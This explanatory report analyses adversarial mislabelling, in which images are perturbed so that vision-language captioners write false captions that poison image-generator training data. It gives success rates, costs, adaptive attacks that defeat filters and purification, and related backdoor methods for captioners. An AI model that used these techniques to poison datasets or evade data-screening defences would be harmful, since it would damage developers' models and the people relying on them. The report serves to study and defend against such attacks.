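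This advantage may not last for images that people post and never update. An attacker might perturb a picture for LLaVA in 2024, but developers might caption it with Qwen2.5-VL in 2025 and a private model in 2026, and a newer captioner may describe the statue correctly. Attackers can keep replacing images on a website they control, but not copies that crawlers have already collected. Developers who use private captioners also prevent attackers from testing their images on the captioner first, although perturbations computed on public models may also work on a private one.

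Captioners could also spread poison from their own training data. Nguyen and colleagues note that BLIP and BLIP2 were trained partly on LAION-400M, and another captioner, OpenCLIP-CoCa, on LAION-2B. Carlini and colleagues had found domains that could be bought in both datasets. OpenAI first trained its captioner on the company's own collection of images and captions, then improved the captioner. Enough false alt text about one concept could in principle teach a captioner to misdescribe that concept, even in pictures nobody had altered. An attacker would have to outweigh the clean captions for that concept in a very large dataset, and Wu and colleagues did not test this attack.

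### Why developers can't read the captions

A false caption would be obvious to anyone who looked at the image beside it, but there are far too many image-caption pairs for people to check. At ten seconds per pair, checking the nearly 5 billion images in Tencent's dataset would take about 14 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 7,000 people.

Spot checks are affordable but would rarely find the poison. If an attacker got 100,000 false pairs into that dataset, one in every 50,000 pairs would be poisoned. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would contain 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so about four out of five such samples would contain none.

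A reviewer who did find a false caption, such as a statue captioned as a cat, would have little reason to suspect an attack, because captioners also make mistakes on their own. In *VIVECaption*, a report from Adobe, Ananth, Liu and Cai (2026) describe captioners that invent details, confuse the relations between objects and miss fine distinctions. They say the resulting mismatched pairs of images and captions already make image models worse.

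Outsiders can't easily check the captions either. According to *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, publishers of recaptioned datasets rarely include an audit of the captions against the images. An outsider could do one only if the publisher supplied the original data, the name of the captioner and the instructions it received, among other things.

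Software can compare captions on a larger scale. Tencent's system keeps an image only if the names in its caption match what separate programs detect in the picture. For TextAtlas5M, a dataset of images containing text, developers compared the output of three captioners, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*. An attacker then has to deceive several models with one perturbation, but the developer has to pay for several captions per image. These checks are meant to catch ordinary errors, and neither source reports testing them on perturbed images.

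### Whether recaptioning makes developers safer

Recaptioning clearly improves a developer's protection against pranksters and angry website owners. Millions of people could write "cat" under a picture of a statue, since it takes no skill. A captioner makes nearly all such mislabeling ineffective, with no extra work for a developer who was going to recaption anyway.

The people who can still poison the dataset need suitable software and enough images. This barrier is fairly low, because researchers have already packaged one such program, Nightshade, for people with no technical training. A similar program for adversarial mislabelling would need only a public captioner and a collection of images.

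A developer's protection therefore depends mainly on which captioner they use and what they do with the old alt text. Running one well-known public captioner and ignoring the alt text stops crude attacks, but leaves the developer exposed to anyone with a program that can fool that captioner. A private captioner makes the attack harder to prepare. Comparing the alt text with both the image and the new caption may reveal mismatches, such as "statue" in the alt text and "cat" in the caption. But alt text is so often wrong that this comparison would also flag many harmless images, and discarding them would lose some of the pictures that recaptioning was meant to save.

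## Attacks that make the captioner write a false caption

Adversarial mislabelling alters a picture so that the captioner describes it falsely, for example by captioning a photograph of a statue as a cat. To test the attack, Wu and colleagues first counted how often altered images misled a captioner, then trained image models on the resulting image-caption pairs and examined the images the models generated.

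### How a statue gets a caption about a cat

A captioner has two main parts, an image encoder that converts the picture into numbers and a language model that turns those numbers into a sentence. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the numbers represent a cat, the sentence will be about a cat.

The attack therefore targets the encoder. The attacker starts with two ordinary images. One of them, x_r, is the image people will see, such as the statue. The other, x_t, shows the concept that the attacker wants the caption to name, such as a cat. Software then searches for the perturbation δ that makes this distance as small as possible:

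Dist(φ(x_r + δ), φ(x_t)), with |δ| at most ε

Here φ is the captioner's image encoder, and Dist measures how far apart two encoded images are. The condition on δ limits the change in any colour value to the budget ε. Within that limit, the software searches for the altered statue photograph whose encoding is closest to that of the cat photograph.

Nightshade minimises a distance of the same form, but in a different network. It shifts the features that the image model trains on and relies on the caption staying correct. Adversarial mislabelling shifts only the input to the captioner's language model. The image model has its own compression network, which the attack does not target, so it should still train on something that looks like a statue, paired with a caption about a cat.

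Attacks on captioners existed before they were used for poisoning. *I See Dead People* (2023) describes one that also works through the image encoder alone, so the attacker doesn't need to run the language model, which takes the most computation, or know anything about it. Many captioners reuse an encoder that someone else trained, so an image that misleads one captioner may mislead others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) makes this point about open models in general, saying that an attacker can prepare an image on a public model and use it against any system with the same encoder.

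### How often it misled three public captioners

Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA, CogVLM and BLIP-3 (also called xGen-MM). They used images from LAION-Aesthetics and from Photo-Concept-Bucket, which contains mostly detailed photographs. They randomly drew 25 pairs from the 100 most common concepts in each collection, with one concept in each pair for the image to show and the other for the false caption to name. The attacker had full access to the captioner.

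An image counted as mislabelled only if its caption met three conditions. The caption had to contain the word for the attacker's concept, omit the word for what the picture really showed, and be closer to the cat photograph than to the statue according to CLIP. This test is fairly strict, because a caption that said "kitten" instead of the intended "cat" would fail it but could do much the same harm.

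| Captioner | Mislabel success, LAION-Aesthetics | Mislabel success, Photo-Concept-Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% |

The choice of captioner made almost no difference, but the type of picture mattered. Many LAION-Aesthetics images show one object on an empty or white background, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this leaves less detail to hide the software's changes. Logos, product shots and flat cartoons would presumably be harder to use for the same reason.

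The researchers also kept an image only if CLIP matched it to its concept with more than 99% confidence, so the results provide little evidence about cluttered scenes in which a statue is one object among many.

When the attack worked, the false captions described the cat photograph precisely. The team measured how well each one matched that photograph and divided the score by that of the photograph's genuine caption. The averages ranged from 90% to 97%. The same calculation for the statue photograph gave 4% to 6%, so the captions described almost nothing that people would see. The precision helps the attacker, because a vague caption such as "an object on a stone base" would teach an image model very little about cats.

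Changing the instruction given to the captioner did not prevent the false captions. The team tried five instructions on CogVLM, including to use as few words as possible, to write the most detailed caption possible and not to speculate. The false captions still matched the cat photograph 94% to 98% as well as a genuine caption did. They were also about as long as genuine ones, around 120 characters on average, so length can't be used to detect them.

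The attack began to work reliably with a pixel-change budget of only 4/255. At 2/255 it still produced some false captions, but they matched the intended concept only about 60% as well as a genuine caption. At the default budget of 16/255, the mislabel success rate against CogVLM on the detailed photographs was 91%, and doubling the budget added little.

### What the false captions did to image models

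In the second stage, Wu and colleagues continued training pretrained image models on 12,500 image-caption pairs. They measured the poison success rate as Shan and colleagues had, using CLIP to sort ten images of each targeted concept into the 100 common concepts. A clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 9%.

They compared the mislabelled images with ordinary dirty-label poison, which pairs the same pictures, unperturbed, with captions changed by hand. The table gives the results for detailed photographs and CogVLM captions, with 125 poison samples per concept.

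| Image model | Poison success, adversarial mislabelling | Poison success, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

FLUX is the most informative of the three models. It has 12 billion parameters, compared with 860 million for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and it uses a transformer, as newer image models increasingly do. The same pairs damaged it at least as badly.

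Wu and colleagues also describe their samples as more potent than dirty-label poison. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, their samples did better with all three captioners and both image collections, by 1 to 10 percentage points. They suspect that the perturbation increases the model's error on each pair, so that training changes the model more, and they did measure larger errors. But the advantage was only one point on SDXL and reversed on FLUX. It is safer to conclude that misleading the captioner harms a model about as much as writing the false captions directly.

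Further tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 varied the number of samples:

| Poison samples per concept | Poison success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

Most of the damage came from the first 50 images. Wu and colleagues write that 25 images were enough for a rate above 60%, but their own figure is 58%.

The team also trained a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 LAION-Aesthetics pairs with captions from LLaVA. With 500 mislabelled images for each of 25 concepts, the poison success rate was 97%.

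### Why 125 images is not a small dose

The training sets in these experiments were small and the share of poison was high. The team attacked 25 concepts at once, so the updates contained 3,125 poison samples:

125 × 25 = 3,125, or 25% of 12,500

The 12,500 poison samples made up 2.5% of the training data for the model trained from scratch. Few outsiders could supply that much of a developer's training data, let alone a quarter of it.

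The share for any one concept is a better measure of the attack's strength, and it can be compared with the earlier experiments by Shan and colleagues. The two teams used different concepts and training routines, so only large differences between their results are informative.

| Experiment | Poison samples for one concept | Training pairs | Share | Poison success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, false captions, update | 750 | 100,000 | 0.75% | 85% |
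| Wu and colleagues, mislabelling, update | 75 | 12,500 | 0.6% | 87% |
| Shan and colleagues, Nightshade, update | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 85% |
| Shan and colleagues, false captions, from scratch | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% | 92% |
| Wu and colleagues, mislabelling, from scratch | 500 | 500,000 | 0.1% | 97% |

Mislabelled images and plain false captions are nearly equal in potency when measured as a share of the training data, both when a model is updated and when it is trained from scratch. Mislabelled images look ten times as potent if one compares only the number of samples, 75 against 750. Nightshade did about as much damage to a finished model with a sixth of the share, but its users have to guess how the image model will represent pictures.

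The updates also repeated the same images many times. Wu and colleagues trained every model for 5,000 steps, and each step on Stable Diffusion 2.1 used 256 images:

5,000 × 256 ÷ 12,500 ≈ 102

The model therefore trained on each poison sample about 100 times. FLUX trained on each about 26 times, which makes its 99% more impressive, and the model trained from scratch did so about five times. A developer who adapts a public model to a small image collection may well repeat images this often, but one who trains on billions of images will usually use each one far fewer times.

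Every poison sample in the updates had already misled the captioner. Wu and colleagues left out the failures to test the effect of 125 successful samples. An attacker who posts images without testing them would need about 137 to get 125 successes at a 91% success rate, or about 174 at 72%. The attacker would need still more if the developer missed some of the images or filtered them out.

A separate weakness of the from-scratch result is that the team had no clean model to compare it with, because training took ten days on one processor and they trained only one model. The 9% baseline comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers trained it on vastly more data. A model trained on five passes through 500,000 pairs may draw many things badly even without poison, so some of the 97% could be ordinary failure. In a similar test by Shan and colleagues, however, unpoisoned models failed no more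 than 8% of the time, so poison probably explains most of the result.

Poison success also includes any failure to draw the concept, whether or not the attacker's replacement appears. Wu and colleagues report that SDXL's pictures often showed the intended replacement, but they give no count. An attacker who wants a particular picture to appear would need that count, but it hardly matters to a vandal or an artist who only wants to spoil the model.

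A quarter of the update was mislabelled, so general damage to the model could also account for some of these failures. Ding and colleagues found that spreading poison over many concepts also ruins pictures of concepts nobody has attacked. Wu and colleagues give no results for untargeted concepts, so we can't tell from their figures how many failures came from general damage. The training routine wasn't the cause, because an update on clean pairs alone left the failure rate at 10%.

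As a rough estimate scaled up from the from-scratch result, an outsider would need a million mislabelled images, or 0.1% of a large developer's billion-image dataset, to poison one common concept. At the success rate of about 72% for LAION-Aesthetics, the developer would have to collect about 1.4 million perturbed images. The number could be lower, since the team tried only a dose of 500 from scratch, and it would be much lower for rare concepts.

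### Captioners that the attacker can't download

The results so far assume that the attacker has the same captioner as the developer. Without it, the standard attack nearly always fails. Wu and colleagues computed perturbed images for one captioner and tested them on others, and fewer than 1% produced the intended caption. A developer could get substantial protection just by using a captioner that the attacker did not expect.

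To remove this limit, the team changed the software to minimise the average distance across eight public image encoders, with the same cap on pixel changes. A perturbation that misleads all eight probably exploits something they have in common, so it is more likely to mislead an encoder the attacker has never seen.

The new images had a mislabel success rate of 73% on LLaVA, 81% on BLIP-3 and 19% on CogVLM, an average of 58%. The captions were also less exact than before. LLaVA was an easy case because it uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, which were among the eight. Wu and colleagues attribute CogVLM's resistance to its newer, differently trained encoder.

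They then turned to two commercial services whose internal workings are secret, Microsoft's Azure AI and Google's Vertex AI.

| Measure | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,000 captions | $0.60 | $1.50 |
| Mislabel success | 42% | 45% |
| Match to the intended concept, compared with a genuine caption | 67% | 58% |
| Poison success, using only images that had worked | 82% | 73% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 73% against commercial captioners. That figure, from the last row, is the share of an image model's pictures that were spoiled after the team trained it on perturbed images that had already misled the service. Fewer than half of the perturbed images misled the service.

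Even the 42% and 45% poison success rates may be too high for typical concepts, because the test used the four concept pairs that had worked best against CogVLM in the earlier experiments. If the team again generated ten pictures per concept, each rate is based on only 40 pictures.

Selecting the images that work is realistic, however, because anyone can pay for captions. Wu and colleagues allowed five queries per image, far fewer than the thousands that older attacks on secret models needed. At Microsoft's price and success rate, an attacker would spend about a dollar to find 125 working images:

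125 ÷ 0.42 × 5 × $0.0006 ≈ $0.89

The same search on Google's service would cost about $2. The attacker still has to hope that the developer uses that service, and that the provider hasn't replaced the model behind it by the time the developer captions the images.

Few developers of very large models are likely to pay list prices. Captioning a billion images would cost $600,000 at Microsoft and $1.5 million at Google, so a large developer has good reason to run its own captioner. Commercial services make more sense for datasets of thousands or a few million images, where 125 false pairs would also matter most.

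Wu and colleagues sent their findings and sample images to researchers at Microsoft and Google. Microsoft acknowledged the message and later replied that, in its assessment, the work had no security impact. The team mentions no assessment from Google.

Microsoft's position is understandable if security means keeping intruders out of its systems and its customers' data, since the attack breaches neither and every captioning service sometimes gets captions wrong. But customers who train on the captions bear the damage, and they can't tell from the output that someone caused an error deliberately. If providers treat such errors as a quality problem, customers will have to find the false captions themselves.

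### Newer captioners

The captioners in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since moved on to others, such as Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment, from perturbed picture to spoiled image model, with these newer captioners. Newer work tests only whether a captioner can still be misled.

Recent studies suggest that the weakness remains. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, from August 2026, uses Wu and colleagues' principle of bringing the encoded version of one image close to that of another. In its example, a vision-language model describes a picture of a military tank as an ambulance. The paper reports strong results on several open models with less computation than previous methods.

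*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes an attack that uses the same changes on any picture, so it doesn't need a new calculation for each one. The encoder divides an image into 577 patches, and the attack changes seven of them, about 1.2% of the image. Parekh reports that 94% to 96% of attempts produced the intended caption. Some of the captions were offensive, and others used slang chosen to evade moderation filters.

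This would save a poisoner most of the work, because someone who controlled 40,800 image addresses could add the same seven patches to every picture. But a developer can search for a pattern that recurs in thousands of unrelated images, and people may be able to see one that replaces whole patches. Wu and colleagues' attack computes a separate perturbation for each picture, so it leaves no such common pattern.

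*AnyAttack* (2024) also reduces the work, by training a model on a large image collection to produce the perturbations. It tested them on CLIP and four vision-language models, including BLIP2, on tasks that included captioning. All of those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current captioners. They do show that researchers are trying to make targeted attacks on such models at scale, which poisoning a large dataset would require.

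Wu and colleagues' attack worked best when the attacker had the developer's captioner, so newer captioners with public weights, such as Qwen2.5-VL, are probably more vulnerable than private ones. CogVLM's 19% suggests that an unfamiliar encoder can substantially hinder the attack, even without a deliberate defence.

### Poisoning the captioner itself

An attacker could also poison a captioner's training data instead of perturbing pictures for a finished captioner. In *Object-oriented backdoor attack against image captioning*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) slightly altered pixels in some of the training images, changing more pixels where a detected object was larger. After training, the captioner described ordinary pictures as well as before, but wrote irrelevant sentences about pictures altered in the same way. Security researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor.

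A developer would struggle to find a backdoor by testing the captioner, because the captioner would pass every test on unmarked pictures. The backdoor is also hard to plant. Li and colleagues assume an attacker with complete access to the training data, but not to the training process. A contractor who prepares data for a captioner might have that access, as might someone who publishes a popular training dataset, but the owner of a few lapsed domains has far less. The attacker would then also have to place marked pictures in the image model's training set.

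*Shadowcast* (2024) describes a way to poison vision-language models with image-text pairs in which the text fits the picture, so that a reviewer sees nothing wrong. An existing model first describes each picture. A language model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrites the description to emphasise the concept that the attacker wants to spread, because an accurate caption may mention it only in passing, which would weaken the poison. Nightshade uses captions that are mostly about one concept for the same reason. The pairs are harmless until the attacker perturbs the pictures so that the model being trained mistakes them for pictures of something else.

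The concept can be a name or a description, so the captioner can learn to misidentify something or to give a misleading description of it. An image generator trained on these misleading descriptions could pick up the same slant.

An attacker who could make a captioner write false captions would not need to place any images in the image model's dataset. Suppose the captioner had learned to label dogs as cats, and 0.1% of a developer's billion images showed dogs. The captioner could then write up to a million false captions for unaltered images. Perturbing that many images and getting them past a crawler would take a huge effort.

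An error on that scale would be much easier to notice than a backdoor. A developer could run the captioner on a thousand pictures of common things and compare the captions with the known contents, which would take a person a few hours. False captions for rare subjects, such as a particular breed of goat, are more likely to be missed because nobody tests a captioner on every rare subject.

Developers often finish training a captioner on a small, hand-picked set, as Google did for PaLI. Poisoned examples in that set would strongly affect the captioner, but an outsider has little chance of tampering with images that the developer's staff choose and describe. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a poisoned captioner harms an image model trained on its captions.

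### Hemlock, a planned tool for artists

Like Nightshade's makers, Wu and colleagues think their attack could deter developers from training on images without permission. They published the code for their attacks on the three public captioners and said they were developing a separate program, Hemlock, for visual artists.

Hemlock does not seem to have come out. In September 2026, the home page of the Glaze project, which also presents Nightshade, offered Glaze 2.2 for download and did not mention Hemlock. The team does not appear to have announced a release date or a cancellation. Until such a program exists, artists would have to run research software, which few are equipped to do.

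Unlike Nightshade's makers, the makers of a finished tool would have to choose which captioners to target and update the program as developers replaced those captioners. The tool would probably also work less well for illustrators who use flat colours, because the attack had poorer results on simple backgrounds.

Artists would also need advice about combining Hemlock with Nightshade, because the two attacks can cancel each other out. Nightshade might give a picture of a dog the features of a cat. If Hemlock then made the captioner label the same picture a cat, the caption would match the features and the model would learn nothing false.

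## What screening and cleaning remove

A developer can act against poison before captioning the images, after captioning them, during training, or once the model is finished. Hash checks come earlier, but they only catch images that changed after the maintainer computed the hashes. Wu and colleagues ran the most complete tests, trying a series of defences against their own attack, adversarial mislabelling. They captioned detailed photographs with CogVLM and used them to update Stable Diffusion 2.1. They chose the four concept pairs on which the attack had worked best, which makes the tests hard for the defences but means each result is based on very few concepts.

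### Processing images before captioning

A perturbation is a precise pattern of small changes that ordinary image processing can disturb. To defend against it, the developer gives the captioner a processed copy of each image. The image model then trains on the original with the resulting caption, so the training images keep their full detail.

Wu and colleagues tried three kinds of processing. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern, which removes much of the finest detail. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each colour value.

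| Processing before captioning | Mislabel success | Poison success |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% |
| Gaussian blur | 11% | 9% |
| Gaussian noise | 26% | 58% |

A clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores about 9% on the last measure, so compression and blur removed the whole effect. Noise prevented about three quarters of the false captions, but the model still failed on more than half of its pictures.

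The earlier dose test helps explain this. If the attacker supplies 125 images per concept and 26% of them still mislead the captioner, about 33 false pairs reach the model. In the dose test, 25 false pairs gave a poison success rate of 58%, and 50 gave 82%. Blur would have let through about 14 pairs, which did no measurable harm. At this dose, a defence had to stop more than 74% of the poison, and 89% was enough. If the attacker supplied more images, a defence would have to stop a larger share.

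Compressing only the copy of an image that goes to the captioner does nothing against Nightshade, because the image model still trains on the perturbed original. A developer could also train on the compressed copies, but Nightshade's makers say its effect survives compression.

### Testing whether a caption is stable

The same fragility can be used to detect a perturbed image. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) describes a system that makes ten altered copies of each picture, using large crops, hidden pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The captioner's image encoder then converts the original and the copies into numbers. These are nearly the same for an ordinary photograph, because the copies still show the same subject. They differ more for a perturbed photograph, because the alterations weaken the perturbation in some copies.

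If the results agree closely enough, the captioner describes the original as usual. If they don't, it describes the original and all ten copies, and software compares the eleven captions. When those captions also disagree, a language model combines them into one, with instructions to keep what most of them mention and drop what appears in only one or two. The language model never receives the picture, so the picture can't directly cause errors in its output.

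The table shows results for one of the three attacks the team tested. That attack comes from the same earlier study as the method of Wu and colleagues. Caption accuracy measures how close a caption is in meaning to one written by a person, where 1 is identical.

| Captioner | Perturbed images detected | Clean images flagged | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, attacked with VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
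| LLaVA | 99.8% | 4.0% | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 99.9% | 4.6% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL | 98.7% | 7.0% | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The system detected at least 91% of perturbed images for every combination of attack and captioner. Kadvil and colleagues report that most of the perturbed images it missed had barely changed the caption. With no defence in place, Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three captioners, also resisted the attack better than the other two.

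Almost all the images the system flags in a real dataset would be clean. If one image in a thousand carries a perturbation and the system flags 5% of clean images, a million images would produce about 50,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 correct ones. A developer who discarded every flagged image would lose about 50 clean images for each poisoned one. VALD keeps the image and rewrites its caption, so false alarms use computing time but don't remove any data. Captions for clean images were as accurate with the system as without it.

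The system can also introduce errors. In one example, the captioner described three motorcycles in most of the altered copies of a noisy picture that showed two, and the combined caption also said three.

Kadvil and colleagues tested only captions and did not train an image model on them. They included an attack designed to withstand cropping. Cropping alone gave no protection against it, but the mixture of alterations restored most of the accuracy. They did not design an attack against the whole mixture.

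Another way to protect a captioner is to train its encoder on perturbed images to make it harder to mislead. Kadvil and colleagues compared their system with FARE, an encoder trained this way. FARE raised LLaVA's accuracy on attacked images from 0.27 to 0.57, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 0.72 to 0.67. Since nearly all images in a dataset are clean, the developer would be accepting slightly worse captions for most of them in exchange for partial protection against a rare threat.

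*PDA* (2026) describes a method for repairing captions after an attack. Software splits a caption into separate claims about the main subject, the number of subjects, a key object, a relation and the scene, then turns each claim into questions for a vision-language model that is given the image. The method corrects a caption without rewriting all of it. If a developer used it against poison, its weak point would be the model that answers the questions. A model that shares the captioner's image encoder might wrongly accept a caption that calls the statue a cat.

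### Filtering the finished pairs

Once each image has a caption, a developer can score the image-caption pairs and discard the worst. A filter with a stricter threshold removes more poison but also more clean data. Wu and colleagues set four filters to the same false positive rate, 5%, to compare them fairly.

| Filter | What it measures | Poison removed | Samples left out of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
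| Image quality | How good the picture looks to a scoring model | 6% | about 117 |
| Caption quality | How closely the wording resembles known good captions | 1% | about 124 |
| Model loss | The error an image model makes on the pair | 45% | about 69 |
| Image-caption alignment | CLIP similarity between picture and caption | 100% | 0 |

The first two filters removed 5% of the poison, no more than discarding 5% of all pairs at random would. The perturbation is too slight to make a photograph look bad, and the image-quality filter remained ineffective even at twice the usual budget for pixel changes. The false captions are also well written. A caption about a cat on a windowsill is recognizable as false only when compared with its image, which shows a statue.

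Model loss is more informative because a trained image model makes a larger error when a picture of a statue has a caption about a cat. But it also makes large errors on clean pictures of unusual things. Wu and colleagues point out that the clean pairs a loss filter discards are likely to be the new and rare ones that would improve the model most. The 69 samples that got through the filter would still be enough to spoil the concept, since 50 were enough in the dose test.

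The alignment filter works because the attack succeeds only if the caption describes something other than the picture, and a low CLIP similarity is a sign of that mismatch. A beautiful photograph and a fluent caption don't hide the mismatch, because the standard attack misleads CogVLM's encoder, not the filter's. The filter still detects a statue in the image and compares it with a caption about a cat.

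This explanation suggests that a perturbation that misled the captioner would probably also mislead a filter that used the same encoder, though the experiment did not test this. Some captioners, including LLaVA, use one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, which a developer's filter might also use. A developer is safer with a filter unrelated to the captioner.

The filter also has to run after captioning, as it did for LLaDA-Image. A check on web text, like those for Qwen-Image and Z-Image, can catch a dirty-label sample but not a false caption that a captioner writes later.

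Clean-label poison passes the alignment test more easily because its captions are correct. In the Nightshade experiments, an alignment filter missed more than half of it. The Nightshade paper also tested a filter for samples that would push the model's weights in an unusual direction during training. At a 10% false positive rate, it found less than 32% of the poison.

A filter that separates poisoned from clean data fairly well on average can still miss most of the poison when it is set to discard very little clean data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) placed poisoned comparisons in the data used at a later stage of development, when developers refine a model with pairs of images and a record of which one people preferred. One statistical filter ranked a poisoned comparison as more suspicious than a clean one about 81% of the time, but when limited to discarding 1% of clean comparisons, it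 caught only 6.4% of the poisoned ones. Human review would not have helped much, because people who judged the poisoned comparisons afresh made the choice the attacker intended 92% of the time.

Newer filters compare samples across the whole dataset instead of judging each pair alone. *TraceGuard* (2026) takes this approach and covers poison whose individual pairs look plausible, such as a correctly captioned picture. It distinguishes low-quality data from data that harms training, because a filter for the first can miss the second. It also describes an older method, DataElixir, which keeps suspect samples but reconstructs their images with a diffusion model and relabels them. No published work appears to test either method against adversarial mislabelling in the training of an image generator.

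### When the attacker knows the defence

Security researchers test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Wu and colleagues found that such an attack restored most of the poison's effect. The alignment filter removed only 6% of samples, and mislabel success after JPEG compression rose from 0% to 89%. Although the team had designed the attack only for compression and the alignment filter, it also achieved mislabel success of 42% against blur and 63% against noise.

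The image models suffered accordingly. Poison success reached 94% with JPEG compression, 86% with noise and 76% with blur.

These results assume an attacker who knows which defences the developer uses and their settings. An outsider who posts pictures on the web rarely knows this. The four concept pairs also favour the attacker. The adaptive figures are therefore best read as the worst case for these defences.

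Keeping the defences secret may help less than this suggests. The team also tested the version of its attack meant for captioners that the attacker can't download. It had not designed this version to resist any defence, yet the alignment filter removed only 13% of the samples. The mislabelling success rate was 77% after JPEG compression, 83% after blur and 70% after noise.

Those last three figures are puzzling, because without any defence this version had misled public captioners only 58% of the time on average, and CogVLM only 19%. The team may have counted only images that had already worked, or used the four easiest concept pairs with a different captioner. The paper does not explain the difference, so the figures show that much of this poison survives processing, but not how much would get through in practice.

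A likelier explanation for the 13% is that the filter is itself a CLIP model, and this version of the attack misleads several public CLIP models at once. A developer with a privately trained matching model might catch far more. Nightshade's creators likewise suggested that a customised matching model could detect their own poison better, but left this for others to test.

### Purification

Purification goes further than blur or compression by having a generative model redraw each image. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds enough random noise to an image to mask a perturbation. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in the lost detail using what it has learned about ordinary pictures. This preserves the main shapes but removes the fine pattern the attacker computed.

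Wu and colleagues ran DiffPure on a whole training set, including images from the adaptive attack, before captioning. Mislabel success fell to 1.7%, the study's strongest result against that attack. But the team had designed those images to resist compression and alignment filtering, not purification. The paper reports no attack designed for DiffPure, so 1.7% is not a worst case.

DiffPure takes a great deal of computing time and leaves many clean images with captions too poor to keep. As the diffusion model redraws a picture, it adds detail that wasn't in the original, and the captioner then describes that detail. The team trained an image model on clean photographs with captions generated from the purified versions. The model drew no birds when prompted for two small birds on rocks by the sea, and it added a third person when prompted for a man and a woman talking at a table.

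The team used DiffPure as supplied, with a model trained on ImageNet. A purifier trained on larger or more varied images might do less damage. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes GridPure, an adaptation that reconstructs high-resolution images patch by patch, and also covers tools aimed at artists' protections, such as LightShed. All of these methods change the image itself, so unlike the alignment filter, they can work on clean-label poison if the developer trains on the cleaned images.

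### Several captioners for each image

A perturbation computed for one captioner rarely misleads another, so a developer could run several captioners on each image. *Sana* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia model whose developers did this to get better captions, not for security. They used four captioners, two sizes each of VILA and InternVL2, and chose among the captions during training. Two sizes of the same captioner may behave similarly, so the four captions may not be fully independent.

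The training program first computes the CLIP similarity c of each caption to the image. It then picks caption i with this probability:

P(cᵢ) = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(cⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over all the captions for the image. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. When τ is near zero, the program always takes the caption with the highest score. At higher temperatures, captions with lower scores are more likely to be chosen.

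Suppose two captioners correctly describe a statue, and their captions each score 0.31. A third describes a cat, and its caption scores 0.12. At τ = 0.05, the program would pick the false caption about 1% of the time. At τ = 1, it would pick it 29% of the time, slightly less than the 33% expected if it ignored the scores.

Wu and colleagues copied the rule with three captioners and tested it against the adaptive attack.

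| Temperature | Mislabel success | Poison success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 84% |
| 1 | 38% | 60% |

At τ = 0 the rule made matters worse because the adaptive attack's false captions have high CLIP scores. Always taking the highest-scoring caption nearly always selects a false one, even when the other captioners are right. At τ = 1 the choice is close to random. A mislabel success rate of 38% is about what one would expect if the attack misled one captioner in three and occasionally a second.

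The team did not report how the standard attack fares against several captioners. Judging by the rule, a low temperature would almost always reject the attack's false captions, because they fit the pictures badly. A low temperature therefore works better against an attacker who hasn't prepared for the CLIP score, while a high one works better against an attacker who has.

Poison success was 60%, lower than the dose test would suggest. A mislabel success rate of 38% leaves about 47 false pairs out of 125, and 50 false pairs had produced 82% poison success in the dose test. Wu and colleagues suggest that choosing among several captions also improves the clean pairs, which then compete better with the poison. Using several captioners did not harm training on clean images, where the failure rate was 10%.

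A developer could instead keep an image only if the captioners agree on what it shows. If one captioner wrote "cat" and two mentioned a statue, the developer would remove the image or check it more closely. VALD applies a similar principle to altered copies of one picture. Wu and colleagues did not test captioner agreement as a filter.

### Training that resists poison

Some methods leave poisoned samples in the dataset and change how the model learns from them. The clearest example protects CLIP-type models rather than image generators.

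*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) presents a method called RoCLIP. In some passes through the data, the training program replaces each image's caption with the best match from a large, changing pool of other captions. A clean picture of a deer will usually get another caption about a deer. If the picture's original caption falsely described a truck, the replacement will usually be about something other than a truck, because early in training the model has not yet learned to connect that picture with trucks. The attack works only if the false pairing is repeated constantly, and the substituted captions interrupt that repetition.

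Yang and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on chosen pictures fell from 93.75% to 12.5%. Those percentages match 15 and 2 successes in 16 attempts, so the number of tests may have been small. The success rate of attacks that rely on a visible trigger patch fell to 0%. When poison made up as much as 1% of the data, substituting captions more often could hold the success rate at 12.5%, but the model did worse on some tasks.

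*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the model's design and training settings but can't change the training itself.

RoCLIP would not transfer easily to an image generator. CLIP can learn from a roughly correct caption, but a generator has to learn which words correspond to which details in a picture. If RoCLIP swapped "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa" for a caption about another dog, it would bring back the vague captions that recaptioning was meant to replace.

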